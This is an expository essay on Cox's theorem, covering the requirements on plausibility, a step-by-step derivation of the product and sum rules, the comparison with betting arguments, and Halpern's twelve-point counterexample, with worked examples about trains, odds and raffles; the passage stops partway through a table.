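# Cox's theorem and whether it binds every rational agent, including artificial ones

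## What does Cox's theorem say, and what would it mean for it to bind an agent?

Cox's theorem, a result in the foundations of probability theory, gives conditions under which degrees of belief have to follow the ordinary rules of probability. It applies to any person or machine that believes things to a greater or lesser degree, as a doctor does about a diagnosis. The physicist Richard T. Cox presented the argument in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, a 1946 article in the *American Journal of Physics*. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of belief rather than as the frequency of an outcome over many trials, often cite the theorem to justify their approach. Writers on artificial intelligence also cite it, because a designer who accepts it knows which rules a machine should use to reason under uncertainty.

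Cox's theorem says that if a system of beliefs meets certain requirements, then its degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, up to a choice of scale. Proving this does not settle who has to accept those requirements.

### Plausibility and the five requirements

A plausibility is a reasoner's degree of belief in a proposition, given some information. It is not yet assumed to obey the rules of probability. The notation (A|X) stands for the plausibility of A on information X. A walker who sees dark clouds over the hills gives rain a different plausibility from a walker who has only read a forecast of dry weather. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) notes that probability in this approach is always conditional on something. When the information also includes a proposition B, the notation becomes (A|B and X), the plausibility of A given B.

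The *number requirement* is that each plausibility be a single real number, so that a reasoner can compare any two. A commuter who meets it can say whether she finds a late train more plausible than a rainy afternoon, even though the two are unrelated.

Under the *equivalence requirement*, propositions that are equivalent in classical logic have equal plausibility. For example, "the shop is not both open and busy" must get the same number as "the shop is shut, or it is not busy".

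Under the *negation requirement*, the plausibility of not-A is a fixed function S of the plausibility of A. So someone who finds rain tomorrow and a home win on Saturday equally plausible must also find no rain and no home win equally plausible.

Under the *conjunction requirement*, the plausibility of "A and B" is a fixed function F of the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. For example, how strongly a traveller expects to catch the early train and get a seat depends only on how strongly she expects to catch it and how strongly she would expect a seat if she did. F must also be continuous, so that small changes in the inputs make small changes in the result, and strictly increasing, so that raising either input raises the result unless the other input represents impossibility.

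The *density requirement* concerns how many beliefs an agent has, whereas the other requirements govern how its beliefs fit together. Consider three propositions, each of which entails the one before: the train is late, it is more than ten minutes late, and it is more than an hour late. They yield three plausibilities: that the train is late, that it is more than ten minutes late given that it is late, and that it is more than an hour late given that it is more than ten minutes late. The requirement is that the agent's beliefs include enough chains of nested propositions like this one to produce triples arbitrarily close to every triple of values between 0 and 1. A traveller whose plausibilities for the train are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 must also have chains with plausibilities arbitrarily close to 0.31, 0.5 and 0.1, and to every other combination.

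Cox's own list was shorter: in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), the book that grew out of his article, he stated only the negation and conjunction requirements as axioms and took the equivalences from Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". He thought it natural to suppose that probabilities are measurable, "under some conditions at least". He did not list density, and his original assumptions were incomplete without something like it. Modern summaries often condense the requirements differently. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* gives three: probabilities are real numbers, they agree with "common sense" (here meaning that they change continuously as information comes in), and two ways of working out the same probability give the same value.

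### What follows if an agent meets them

If a system of plausibilities meets all five requirements, it is *isomorphic to probability*. This means that one order-preserving change of scale, applied to every plausibility, turns the system into a probability function p that obeys two rules.

- The product rule: p(A and B|X) = p(A|B and X) p(B|X)
- The sum rule: p(A|X) + p(not-A|X) = 1

A change of scale is order-preserving if whatever was more plausible before the change is still more plausible after it. The simplest example is converting odds to probabilities. A bookmaker who puts a horse's chance at 3 to 1 in favour and a statistician who puts it at 0.75 express the same belief on different scales, and the formula p = o/(1 + o) converts the odds o to the probability p.

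The bookmaker's numbers break both rules as written. If the odds for a win are 3, the odds against it are 1/3, and these do not add up to 1. If the horse's odds of running well are 3, and its odds of winning given that it runs well are 1, multiplying them gives 3, which is too high for both together. But for anything short of certainty, the bookmaker has his own fixed functions, S(x) = 1/x for negation and F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y) for conjunction. The second gives odds of 3/5, which convert to a probability of 0.375, the same as the statistician gets from 0.75 × 0.5. Cox compared the choice of scale to measuring the pitch of a staircase, since the same staircase can be described by an angle or by the ratio of a step's height to its width.

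Some sets of beliefs cannot be converted into probabilities in this way. Someone who finds "an earthquake will cause a flood here next year" more plausible than "there will be a flood here next year" ranks a conjunction above one of its parts. Every order-preserving change of scale keeps that ranking, which no probability function allows.

The theorem fixes how an agent's beliefs fit together but leaves open its prior beliefs, the ones it holds before the evidence arrives. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, works through a medical test that detects 95% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 85% of healthy people. If 1% of people have the disease, a doctor who starts from that rate gets a probability of about 6% that a patient who tests positive has it. A second doctor, who has reason to start from 30% for the same patient, gets about 73% from the same test.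 Both have obeyed the product and sum rules, so neither can use the theorem to correct the other.

Cox showed that the rules forbid giving every proposition a probability of one half when nothing is known about it. The product rule lets a reasoner split "A and B" in either order, so p(A) p(B|A) = p(B) p(A|B) on any information. If ignorance made p(A) and p(B) both one half, p(B|A) would always equal p(A|B). Since "this animal is a dog" makes "this animal is a mammal" certain, learning that an animal is a mammal would then make it certain that the animal is a dog. Cox concluded that without any information, probabilities other than those of certainty and impossibility are undefined. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who did more than anyone to make the theorem known, also saw that something beyond the rules had to supply the numbers. In *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* he described the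 general problem of statistical inference as finding new consistent principles for turning raw information into numerical probabilities, and he thought that many such principles were still undiscovered.

### From Cox's axioms to Jaynes's robot

The logician John Venn listed ways in which people come to believe things without being sure of them, such as from witnesses, from memory and through long calculations, and questioned whether one set of laws could cover them all. Cox argued that a single scheme could apply to every kind of uncertain inference, because he found the same structure in each case on Venn's list. The claim is a conjunction, and each part adds its own uncertainty, just as each toss does in a run of luck at dice. For example, the medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville wrote that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. For that to be probable on his word, he must have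 been writing from recollection and not from fancy, his memory must have held over the years, and he or his informants must have truly seen the Ark.

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) presented the axioms as properties that designers would want in a reasoning robot. He thought debate about how human brains reason was full of emotion and misunderstanding, so he asked instead how to build a machine that would carry out useful plausible reasoning on clearly defined principles. The robot's brain "is to be designed by us", and it handles only propositions that are definitely true or false. It can consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not whether Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. For Jaynes, the most primitive axiom was that two propositions with the same truth value are equally plausible, even if it takes immense mathematical labour to show that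 they are equivalent.

Jaynes called his criteria of rationality "nearly inescapable", and he thought that a rational person who discovered he was violating one of them would wish to revise his thinking. He also told readers who saw no resemblance between the robot's reasoning and their own that they were free to reject the robot and design another. Both attitudes appear within a few pages, and later writers have tended to adopt one or the other.

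### What Cox intended, and what people now claim

During an exchange about whether the theorem had a counterexample, Paul Snow complained of a more lasting problem in *counterexample to cox* (1999): readers had misinterpreted Cox's work as legislating "the obligatory use of single-distribution probabilistic belief models". Such a model gives an agent one exact probability for every proposition, rather than, say, a range. Snow held that Cox thought otherwise, and that many of the popular non-Bayesian ways of handling uncertainty fit within Cox's notion of reasonable belief.

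Cox's 1961 book gives Snow some support. In a chapter on measurement, Cox wrote that probable inference is usually more like measuring a trail of smoke than counting children in a playground, because the probabilities are not well defined. His example is a remark that at least three rivals are more likely than a certain politician to win the nomination, and that even if he wins it, he has no better than an even chance of election. The remark gives no exact probabilities, but the rules still imply that his chance of nomination is below 1/4 and his chance of winning office is therefore below 1/8. So Cox thought the rules governed reasoning even where exact numbers were unavailable, which falls short of requiring every agent to have a complete set of them. But the book also claims that its rules hold for probable inference "of every kind".

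Kevin Van Horn, another participant, doubted that Cox's opinions mattered, since he thought ideas should be judged on their merits. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who called himself a fan of probability, agreed with him on that point in *Re: counterexample to cox* (Halpern, 1999) but disagreed on most others, including Van Horn's view that Jaynes's arguments were very convincing. Halpern had drawn up several sets of assumptions strong enough to force a probabilistic model and found none of them particularly compelling. He asked anyone who uses such an argument to list exactly what it assumes, which he said very few people had done.

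That request has had mixed success. De Vries, writing in March 2026 for engineers who build robots, first says that "if we accept that Cox's axioms should hold", then we must process new information by the sum and product rules. His next sentence drops the condition and says the two rules account for all *rational* information processing. He names three assumptions (beliefs are real numbers, comparisons of plausibility are consistent, and different routes to a belief agree) but omits the conjunction and density requirements, so a reader could accept all three without accepting enough for the theorem.

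*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) also argues conditionally that anyone who accepts the assumptions is "de facto forced to accept probability" in order to be compatible with logic. But the assumptions go beyond compatibility with logic. They require fixed functions S and F to govern negation and conjunction at every degree of belief between true and false, and this requirement singles out probability. Classical logic has no such requirement because it deals only with true and false.

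Other papers make stronger claims. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, a review by Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), first describes Bayesian probability as mathematically proven to be the unique consistent approach to inference under uncertainty, without stating any conditions. Two pages later, it describes Bayesian probability as "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths" under "certain natural assumptions", which it gives in a footnote. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies the theorem to the law of evidence, where one school holds that courts compare how plausible the two sides' explanations are and do not calculate probabilities. The paper uses Cox to argue that this account is compatible with the probabilistic one, and credits Jaynes with the view that probability is "not an optional add-on to rational inference". Jaynes did argue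 for something that strong, but he also gave his readers a way to avoid the conclusion.

### Three senses of "force"

These writers can disagree so widely about a single theorem partly because "force" covers three different claims.

One way the theorem could bind an agent is by logical consequence. An agent that accepts the theorem's requirements but reasons by rules that cannot be rescaled into the rules of probability has contradicted itself. A complete proof establishes this for humans and machines alike, but only if they have accepted the requirements.

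A stronger claim is that the requirements are a norm, which an agent would be irrational to reject. The proof does not support this claim, so each requirement needs its own defence, and some reasoners do reject one or more of them. Jaynes's test is whether a rational person who found a violation would wish to change. This is a fair way to begin, but it supports some requirements better than others. Most people who learned that they had given different plausibilities to two wordings of one proposition would want to correct themselves. It is much harder to imagine anyone wanting to change because her plausibilities for propositions about trains do not come close to every possible triple of numbers.

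Another claim is a prediction that capable agents will come to reason by probability, regardless of what they accept or ought to accept. Jaynes did not make this prediction. He wrote that his topic was the normative principles of logic, and he set psychology and neurophysiology aside. The theorem does not address learning, training or competition between agents, so the prediction needs an added premise about one of these, for instance that agents which violate the theorem's requirements do worse and that designers or rivals will eliminate them. Unlike the theorem, such a premise can be tested on existing systems.

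### The argument from betting

The best-known alternative argument for the rules of probability is the *sure-loss argument*, also called the Dutch book argument. It treats an agent's degrees of belief as the prices at which it will buy or sell bets. If those prices break the rules, an opponent can make a set of bets with the agent on which the agent loses money whatever happens.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities avoids sure loss if and only if it is consistent with some probability function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies his result to AI agents with a score that measures how far an opponent could exploit an agent's stated probabilities. The score is zero when the probabilities are coherent, and computing it does not require knowing which events took place.

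Cox's argument involves no bets or penalties, and it can lead to a different conclusion from a betting argument about the same numbers. Suppose an agent gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. If it uses these numbers as prices in pounds for tickets that pay £1, it will spend £1.20 on a pair of which exactly one pays out, and lose 20 pence whether or not it rains. Yet the numbers may still satisfy Cox's conditions. Raised to the power 1.37, they become about 0.61 and 0.39, which add up to 1. If the same conversion also turns all the agent's other plausibilities into probabilities, then the agent was reasoning by probability on an unfamiliar scale, and its mistake was to use that scale for prices.

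One can therefore defend probability as a norm by pointing to the money an agent would lose by violating it, provided that the agent is willing to bet at its stated degrees of belief. Cox's argument doesn't require that willingness, and it covers beliefs on which nobody will ever settle a bet, such as whether Beethoven met Berlioz. But the proof doesn't show that an agent loses anything by rejecting one of Cox's requirements, so the requirements have to be justified on their own merits.

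## How are the rules of probability derived from the requirements?

Several times in the derivation, a reasoner works out the plausibility of one proposition in two ways. The two ways differ only in how they word the proposition, so the equivalence requirement makes the answers equal. Each equality is an equation that F or S has to satisfy. The equation for F leads to the product rule, and the equations for S then lead to the sum rule. In three places, the proof establishes an equation only for numbers the agent assigns as plausibilities, but then uses it for all numbers.

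### What the plausibility of "A and B" depends on

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, Jaynes imagined a robot that judges "A and B" in two steps. It first decides whether B is true and then, having accepted B, decides whether A is true. The corresponding plausibilities are (B|X) and (A|B and X), where X is the robot's background information. If B is false, "A and B" is false too, so the plausibility of A without B doesn't matter. In Cox's example, a long bank statement is less likely than a short one to end with the right balance, because a mistake in any one addition makes the balance wrong.

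The conjunction requirement therefore takes the form

(A and B|X) = F[(B|X), (A|B and X)].

"A and B" and "B and A" are the same proposition, so the reasoner could start with A instead. Applying the same F to (A|X) and (B|A and X) must then give the same result.

The plausibility of "A and B" cannot be a function of only (A|X) and (B|X), the plausibilities of the two parts taken separately. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and let A be "the coin will land heads". If B is also "the coin will land heads", then "A and B" is as plausible as heads. If B is "the coin will land tails", then "A and B" is impossible. Heads and tails are equally plausible, so the function's inputs would be the same in both cases, but its outputs would have to differ. In Jaynes's example, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the person's right eye is brown,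 but hardly plausible that both are true.

*Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (Holik, Plastino and Sáenz, 2018) mistakenly summarises Cox's premises by making the plausibility of "a or b" a function of the separate plausibilities of a and b. The coin example rules this out too, because heads and tails are equally plausible, yet "heads or heads" is only as plausible as heads, while "heads or tails" is certain. The product rule the paper derives contains the conditional plausibility that its premise omits.

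Other pairs of inputs fail too. If F took (A|B and X) and (B|A and X), it could not distinguish some likely propositions from unlikely ones. When A and B are two wordings of "a comet will hit the station", each is certain given the other, so both inputs are certainty. Two wordings of "the train will be late" give the same inputs, so F would return the same output and the agent would have to find a comet strike as plausible as a late train. F also cannot take (A|X) and (A|B and X), because every proposition B would then get the same plausibility. If A is "the train will be late or it won't", both inputs are certainty whatever B is, but "A and B" is exactly as plausible as B.

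There are four plausibilities to choose from: (A|X), (B|X), (A|B and X) and (B|A and X). They form eleven combinations of two or more, and Jaynes credits Tribus (1969) with showing that all but the two used above violate common sense in some extreme case. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, also considered single plausibilities, and eliminated thirteen of the resulting fifteen combinations. To rule out the combinations of three and four, they had to assume that F is smooth and increases with each of its inputs.

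Both eliminations assume that some selection from these four numbers determines the plausibility of the conjunction. They are good arguments about which numbers F should take, but they give no reason to believe that a fixed F exists, or to reject the view that the plausibility of "A and B" also depends on something else, such as how much evidence each number is based on.

### Three propositions and two groupings

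Consider a bank statement with three additions, and let C, B and A say that the first, second and third additions are right. Write

- x for (C|X), the plausibility that the first addition is right
- y for (B|C and X), the plausibility that the second is right if the first is
- z for (A|B and C and X), the plausibility that the third is right if the first two are.

A clerk who wants the plausibility that all three are right can treat the first two as a unit. Their joint plausibility is F(x, y), and combining this with z gives F(F(x, y), z). She can also treat the last two as a unit. Given that the first addition is right, their joint plausibility is F(y, z), and combining x with this gives F(x, F(y, z)). Both results are plausibilities of one proposition, "A and B and C", so

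F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This is associativity, the property that lets people write 2 × 3 × 5 without brackets. It excludes many functions that look reasonable at first. For example, the average of the two inputs is continuous and strictly increasing, but with x = 0.9, y = 0.8 and z = 0.5 it gives 0.675 if the clerk combines x and y first and 0.775 if she combines y and z first.

This is the first step in the proof that extends a result from some values to all values. The clerk's reasoning shows that the equation holds for the triple x, y, z from her three additions and for any other triple that comes from three of her propositions, but it doesn't cover the remaining triples. The density requirement and the continuity of F together extend the equation to those. If the two sides differed at some triple, they would also differ at every triple close enough to it, because F is continuous.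 But the density requirement guarantees that one of those nearby triples comes from the agent's propositions, where the two sides are equal. A finite domain has only finitely many propositions, so the density requirement cannot hold there and this step can fail.

Authors handle this step differently. Jaynes wrote that the two expressions "must always be the same" and went straight on to solve the equation. Podobnik and Živko assume that for each proposition there are states of information on which its plausibility takes every value in some interval, but this covers only one plausibility at a time, and associativity involves three at once. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew an earlier charge that Cox had overlooked the problem, after Snow pointed out that Cox's 1946 article explicitly assumes associativity for all values. Halpern thought this made matters worse for the theorem,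 because associativity for all values is a strong assumption, and once it is made, most of the derivation of multiplication is done.

### From associativity to the product rule

Mathematicians have studied the associativity equation since Niels Henrik Abel wrote about it in 1826, and by 1966 János Aczél could list 98 works that discussed or used it. The result that matters for Cox's theorem is that if F is associative, continuous and strictly increasing, there is an order-preserving scale w on which F becomes multiplication:

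w(F(x, y)) = w(x) w(y).

The bookmaker who reports odds and combines them by F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y) illustrates how such a scale arises. Suppose an observer knows this formula but has never heard of probability. She picks any value between impossibility and certainty, such as odds of 1, and assigns it 1/2 on the new scale. For the scale to turn F into multiplication, F(1, 1) = 1/3 must become 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Likewise, F(1, 1/3) = 1/7 must become 1/8, and F(1, 1/7) = 1/15 must become 1/16. Associativity guarantees that four 1s combine to 1/15 however she groups them. Without it, the same odds could be assigned two different values on the scale.

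She fills in the values between these by taking roots. The odds d that give 1 when combined with themselves satisfy d²/(1 + 2d) = 1. The positive solution is d = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so she must assign these odds the square root of 1/2, about 0.71. Repeating this with further roots and combinations gives her values as close together as she likes, and continuity determines the rest. Her final scale is w = x/(1 + x), the usual conversion from odds to probability, although she used only the bookmaker's way of combining his numbers.

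The construction also depends on the other two conditions on F. Continuity ensures that the roots exist, and strict increase ensures that each root is unique and that repeated combination lowers the value. The function that returns the smaller of its two inputs is associative and continuous but not strictly increasing. Under this function, 0.5 combined with 0.5 is still 0.5, so the value assigned to 0.5 on a multiplicative scale would have to equal its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1. Halpern describes a system, built by Dubois and Prade in 1990, that uses this function for conjunction and 1 − x for negation and cannot be rescaled into probability.

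Cox's own proof took a shorter way and needed more. He assumed that F is twice differentiable, meaning that F has a slope everywhere and that the slope itself changes smoothly. In the version that Jaynes gives, the proof starts from the ratio of two slopes,

G(x, y) = (slope of F in its second input)/(slope of F in its first input).

Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and to y, and dividing one result by the other, shows that G(x, y) G(y, z) does not depend on y. G must therefore have the form r H(x)/H(y), for some function H of a single variable and some positive constant r. Integrating then gives w(F(y, z)) = w(y) w(z)^r, where w is the exponential of the integral of 1/H. Substituting this into the associativity equation gives w(z) the exponent r² on one side and r on the other, so r must be 1. For the bookmaker's F, the ratio of slopes is x(1 + x) divided by y(1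 + y), so H(x) = x(1 + x), and the integral again gives w = x/(1 + x).

Aczél's theorem reaches the same conclusion from continuity and strict increase alone, though its proof fills eleven pages of his book. The weaker assumptions matter to anyone who wants to use the theorem as a norm, because a person may well agree that a tiny change in one belief shouldn't make another belief jump, and still have no view on whether the slope of F changes smoothly.

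On the scale w, the conjunction requirement has become the product rule:

w(A and B|X) = w(B|X) w(A|B and X).

The product rule fixes the values of certainty and impossibility. If A is certain, then "A and B" is as plausible as B, so w(B|X) = w(A|X) w(B|X), and certainty must have the value 1. If A is impossible, then "A and B" is impossible whatever B is, so w(A|X) = w(A|X) w(B|X), and impossibility must have the value 0 or, as Jaynes pointed out, infinity. Infinity applies to scales on which larger numbers mean less plausible, like that of a gambler who writes "one in 4" as 4 and "one in 10" as 10, and multiplies them to get one in 40. Replacing w with 1/w converts such a scale to one that runs from 0 to 1, without changing what it expresses.

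The product rule still does not determine a unique scale, because if w satisfies it, so does w raised to any positive power. For example, the observer could have assigned 1/4 rather than 1/2 to odds of 1. Odds of 1/3 would then have received 1/16 rather than 1/4, and odds of 1/7 would have received 1/64 rather than 1/8. Each value would have been the square of the original, and multiplication would have worked just as well.

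### Negation and the sum rule

The rule for negation determines which power of w to use. For convenience, S now acts on plausibilities already on the scale w, so that w(not-A|X) = S(w(A|X)). This loses no generality, because w is continuous and order-preserving.

The sum rule also relies on S being decreasing, so that the more plausible A is, the less plausible not-A is. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, requires that S never increase, because an agent who becomes more certain of A should not also become more certain of not-A. Cox's article instead required S to be twice differentiable, although Van Horn finds that the proof in its appendix also relies on S being strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. For nested propositions, the product rule already implies the right direction, because it never makes a proposition more plausible than one it entails.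 If C entails A, then not-A entails not-C, so A is at least as plausible as C, and not-A is at most as plausible as not-C.

One equation for S comes from double negation. Since "it is not the case that the train is not late" means the same as "the train is late", applying S twice must return the starting value:

S(S(x)) = x.

Here the proof extends an equation from some values to all for a second time. The reasoning establishes the equation only when x is the plausibility of one of the agent's propositions, but the later steps use it for every x from 0 to 1.

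Many functions satisfy the double negation equation, including S(x) = 1 − x and S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), both of which fall steadily from 1 to 0. Choosing between them requires a proposition involving both negation and conjunction. Let A be "the train will be at most an hour late" and B be "the train will be more than ten minutes late". At least one of them must be true, and both are true if the train is between ten minutes and an hour late. Let x = w(A|X) and y = w(B|X).

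An agent can find the plausibility of "A and B" by starting from A:

1. By the product rule, it is x times the plausibility of B given A.
2. By negation, the plausibility of B given A is S of the plausibility of not-B given A.
3. By the product rule again, the plausibility of not-B given A is the plausibility of "A and not-B" divided by x.
4. A train that is at most ten minutes late is certainly at most an hour late. So "A and not-B" is the same proposition as not-B, and its plausibility is S(y).

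Putting these together, the plausibility of "A and B" is x S[S(y)/x]. Starting from B, the agent reasons in the same way with the two propositions exchanged, and finds y S[S(x)/y]. The results must agree:

x S[S(y)/x] = y S[S(x)/y].

The function S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) now fails. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, it gives the middle range of delays a plausibility of about 0.329 when the agent starts from A and about 0.318 when the agent starts from B. With S(x) = 1 − x, both routes give 0.3.

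This is the third place where the proof goes from some values to all. The train example shows that the equation holds for one pair of numbers, x and y. Other pairs of propositions, where at least one in each pair must be true, show that it holds for other pairs of numbers. The proof needs it to hold for every pair from 0 to 1 with S(y) no greater than x. In Jaynes's derivation, not-B is "A and D" for another proposition D, and he argued that because D is arbitrary, suitable choices of D will produce every value. That is true only if the agent's propositions include those choices, as the density requirement ensures. In the proof by J. B. Paris that Halpern follows, the fact that S is decreasing helps to show that S is continuous. Density then extends both equations for S to all values.

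Halpern finds it hard to see the equation with two variables as a natural requirement, and he notes that nobody who discussed Cox's result, apart from Paris, seems to have mentioned it. He calls associativity and S(S(x)) = x natural mathematical assumptions, but the only reason he sees to impose even these on all numbers from 0 to 1 is that they provably hold for some of them. In a 1978 paper, Cox avoided the issue by assuming from the start that S(x) = 1 − x. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem less compelling, since it assumes much of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

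If both equations hold everywhere, S must have the form

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

for some positive number m. It is easy to check that such functions work. Substituting one into x S[S(y)/x] gives (x^m + y^m − 1)^(1/m), and exchanging x and y leaves this expression unchanged, which is just what the equation demands. It is harder to show that no other functions work. Podobnik and Živko assume, as Cox did, that S is twice differentiable. They write u for S(y)/x and v for S(x)/y, so that the equation becomes x S(u) = y S(v). They differentiate it in several ways and combine the results until x and y drop out. What remains is an expression in u alone, equal to the same expression in v alone. Since u and v can vary separately, the expression must be constant, and integrating it twice gives the formula, with m coming from the constant. Aczél again reached the result without differentiability. Jaynes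 did not think this mattered much for S, because if the equations had led to functions without slopes he would have rejected the whole theory as contrary to common sense.

Written out for a proposition A, the formula says that

w(A|X)^m + w(not-A|X)^m = 1.

Now define p = w^m. Raising w to a power keeps the product rule, as the observer of the bookmaker found, and the equation for negation loses its exponent:

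- p(A and B|X) = p(B|X) p(A|B and X)
- p(A|X) + p(not-A|X) = 1.

These are the product and sum rules, and p is the rescaling of the agent's original plausibilities that the theorem guarantees.

### An agent that reports squares

Suppose an agent reports the square of each probability. It gives rain a plausibility of 0.36 and no rain 0.16. These numbers would be wrong as probabilities, because they add up to 0.52 instead of 1.

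If the agent gives rain a plausibility of 0.36, and strong wind 0.25 on the assumption of rain, it gives "rain and strong wind" 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09. So F(x, y) = xy, and the usual product rule holds on the agent's own scale. Podobnik and Živko observe that replacing every probability with its nth root, for any n, preserves the product rule and changes only the sum rule. Squaring has the same effect.

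The difference appears in negation, where the agent's rule is S(x) = (1 − √x)², which gives S(0.36) = (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. This is the general formula with m = 1/2. An observer who knows only the two reports about rain can find m by solving 0.36^m + 0.16^m = 1, then raise the reports to the power 1/2 to recover 0.6 and 0.4. The power 1.37 that corrected the plausibilities 0.7 and 0.5 in the betting example comes from solving 0.7^m + 0.5^m = 1. Taking the square root also converts the conjunction's plausibility from 0.09 to 0.3, which equals 0.6 × 0.5.

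One pair of reports fixes m, and the same m must fit every other pair. If the agent gives 0.64 to a home win, it must give 0.04 to the home team not winning, because the square roots of these numbers, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1. If it gave 0.5 to both instead, only m = 1 would make them add up to 1, but with m = 1 the rain reports add up to 0.52. An agent that multiplies its plausibilities for conjunctions and gives both the rain reports and the two reports of 0.5 can't be using probabilities on an unfamiliar scale, so it has broken at least one of the requirements.

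If an agent combines plausibilities by multiplying them, its only remaining choice is which power to raise them to, but it does not have to multiply. Podobnik and Živko give the example of an agent that reports the logarithm of each probability. Certainty is then 0, every other plausibility is negative, and the agent adds where others multiply. Podobnik and Živko prefer probabilities only because the rules are simplest on that scale.

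### Bayes' rule and the rest of the calculus

Bayes' rule takes one line. The product rule allows the agent to split "A and B" in either order, so p(A|B and X) p(B|X) = p(B|A and X) p(A|X), and if p(B|X) is not zero, dividing by it gives

p(A|B and X) = p(B|A and X) p(A|X)/p(B|X).

The doctor who started from a disease rate of 1% was using this formula. A positive result can come from a sick patient or a healthy one, so its total probability is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.158. Sick patients contribute 0.0095 of that, so the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick is 0.0095/0.158, or about 6%, as she found.

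The total of 0.158 uses another consequence of the two rules. Given B, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, and multiplying both by p(B|X) shows that

p(B|X) = p(A and B|X) + p(not-A and B|X).

Applying this to the proposition "A or B" splits it into the case where A is true, which has probability p(A|X), and the case where A is false and B is true, which has probability p(B|X) − p(A and B|X). So

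p(A or B|X) = p(A|X) + p(B|X) − p(A and B|X).

No further rule is necessary, because "and" and "not" are enough to build every combination of propositions in classical logic. Four basic propositions can be true or false together in 16 ways. Jaynes notes that once an agent has probabilities for these 16 cases, the rules fix the probability of all 65,536 propositions that it can build from the four.

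Ordinary deduction is the extreme case. If the information X includes "A entails B", then "A and B" is as plausible as A. The product rule then gives p(B|A and X) = 1 whenever A is possible, which is the step from "A entails B" and "A" to "B".

### Finite and countable additivity

If A and B cannot both be true, the last term in the formula for "A or B" is zero, so their probabilities add. Repeating the argument extends this to any finite number of exclusive propositions, a property called finite additivity. Most probability textbooks follow Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms and also require countable additivity, meaning that the probabilities must add even for an endless list of exclusive propositions, such as "the first heads comes on toss 1", "the first heads comes on toss 2", and so on.

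Cox's requirements do not imply countable additivity, which concerns infinite lists of propositions. The requirements govern "not" and "and" for one or two propositions at a time, so an agent that applies them repeatedly only ever covers a finite number of propositions.

Many problems that seem to involve an infinite list of cases can be solved with finite additivity alone. One example is finding the probability that the first heads from a fair coin comes on an even-numbered toss. For tosses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, 1/256 and 1/1024, which add up to 341/1024. Otherwise, the proposition can be true only if the first ten tosses are all tails, which has probability 1/1024. The answer therefore lies between 341/1024 and 342/1024, and considering more tosses narrows the range around 1/3, so the answer must be exactly 1/3.

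In other cases the difference matters, as when someone has written down a positive whole number and an agent wants to give every such number the same probability. That probability can't be above 0, because enough numbers would then have a total probability above 1. So the agent gives each number probability 0, and gives probability 1 to the proposition that some positive whole number was written down. These beliefs are compatible with the product rule, the sum rule and everything that follows from them, but they violate countable additivity, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1.

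Holik and colleagues write that Cox arrived at the same results as Kolmogorov's axioms, but their version of the axioms includes addition over infinite lists. An agent can accept all of Cox's requirements and still hold the beliefs about the unknown number that Kolmogorov's axioms rule out. It would need a further assumption about infinite collections of propositions to exclude those beliefs.

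## What does Halpern's counterexample show?

The derivation relies on the density requirement at three points to extend an equation from the agent's own plausibilities to all values. Without that requirement, the theorem is false. Halpern's *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) describes an agent with beliefs about only twelve possibilities. The agent meets all the other requirements, but no change of scale turns its plausibilities into probabilities.

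### The minimum rule

In *The logical view of conditioning and its application* (1990), Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a simpler system, where F returns the smaller of its two inputs and S(x) = 1 − x.

An agent can follow both rules with only three plausibilities: 1 for certain propositions, 0 for impossible ones and 1/2 for everything else. Suppose one of three horses, Ash, Birch or Cedar, must win a race. The agent gives 1/2 to Ash winning and 1/2 to Ash not winning, as S requires. It also gives 1/2 to "Ash or Birch will win", and 1/2 to Ash winning given that Ash or Birch wins. The smaller of these last two numbers is 1/2, which is also what it gives to Ash winning, so no change of scale can turn its F into multiplication.

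Cox's smoothness condition excludes the minimum as a choice of F. Raising the smaller input raises the minimum by the same amount, but once that input exceeds the other, raising it further has no effect. The slope therefore jumps from 1 to 0 where the inputs are equal, whereas Cox assumed that F's slope changes smoothly everywhere. The condition doesn't yet exclude the agent at the racecourse, because that agent only uses the inputs 0, 1/2 and 1, and some smooth functions agree with the minimum at all of those.

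Requiring F to be strictly increasing does exclude the agent. The agent needs F(1/2, 1/2) to be 1/2, but it also needs F(1/2, 1) to be 1/2, because combining a proposition with a certainty leaves the proposition's plausibility unchanged. A strictly increasing function can't give the same result in both cases.

The agent is also hard to defend because it finds "Ash or Birch" no more plausible than Ash alone. Two exclusive propositions, each with plausibility 1/2, sometimes combine to 1/2, as Ash and Birch do, and sometimes to 1, as "Ash or Birch" and Cedar do. Dubois and Prade pointed out the corresponding fault in their own example, where no fixed function gives the plausibility of "A or B" from those of exclusive propositions A and B. Halpern's agent has none of these faults.

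### Twelve players in four teams

Halpern attached weights to twelve abstract points. A raffle with one winning ticket makes the construction easier to follow. Twelve players, in four teams of three, hold as many tickets as Halpern's points have weight:

| Team | Players | Tickets held by each | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 11 |
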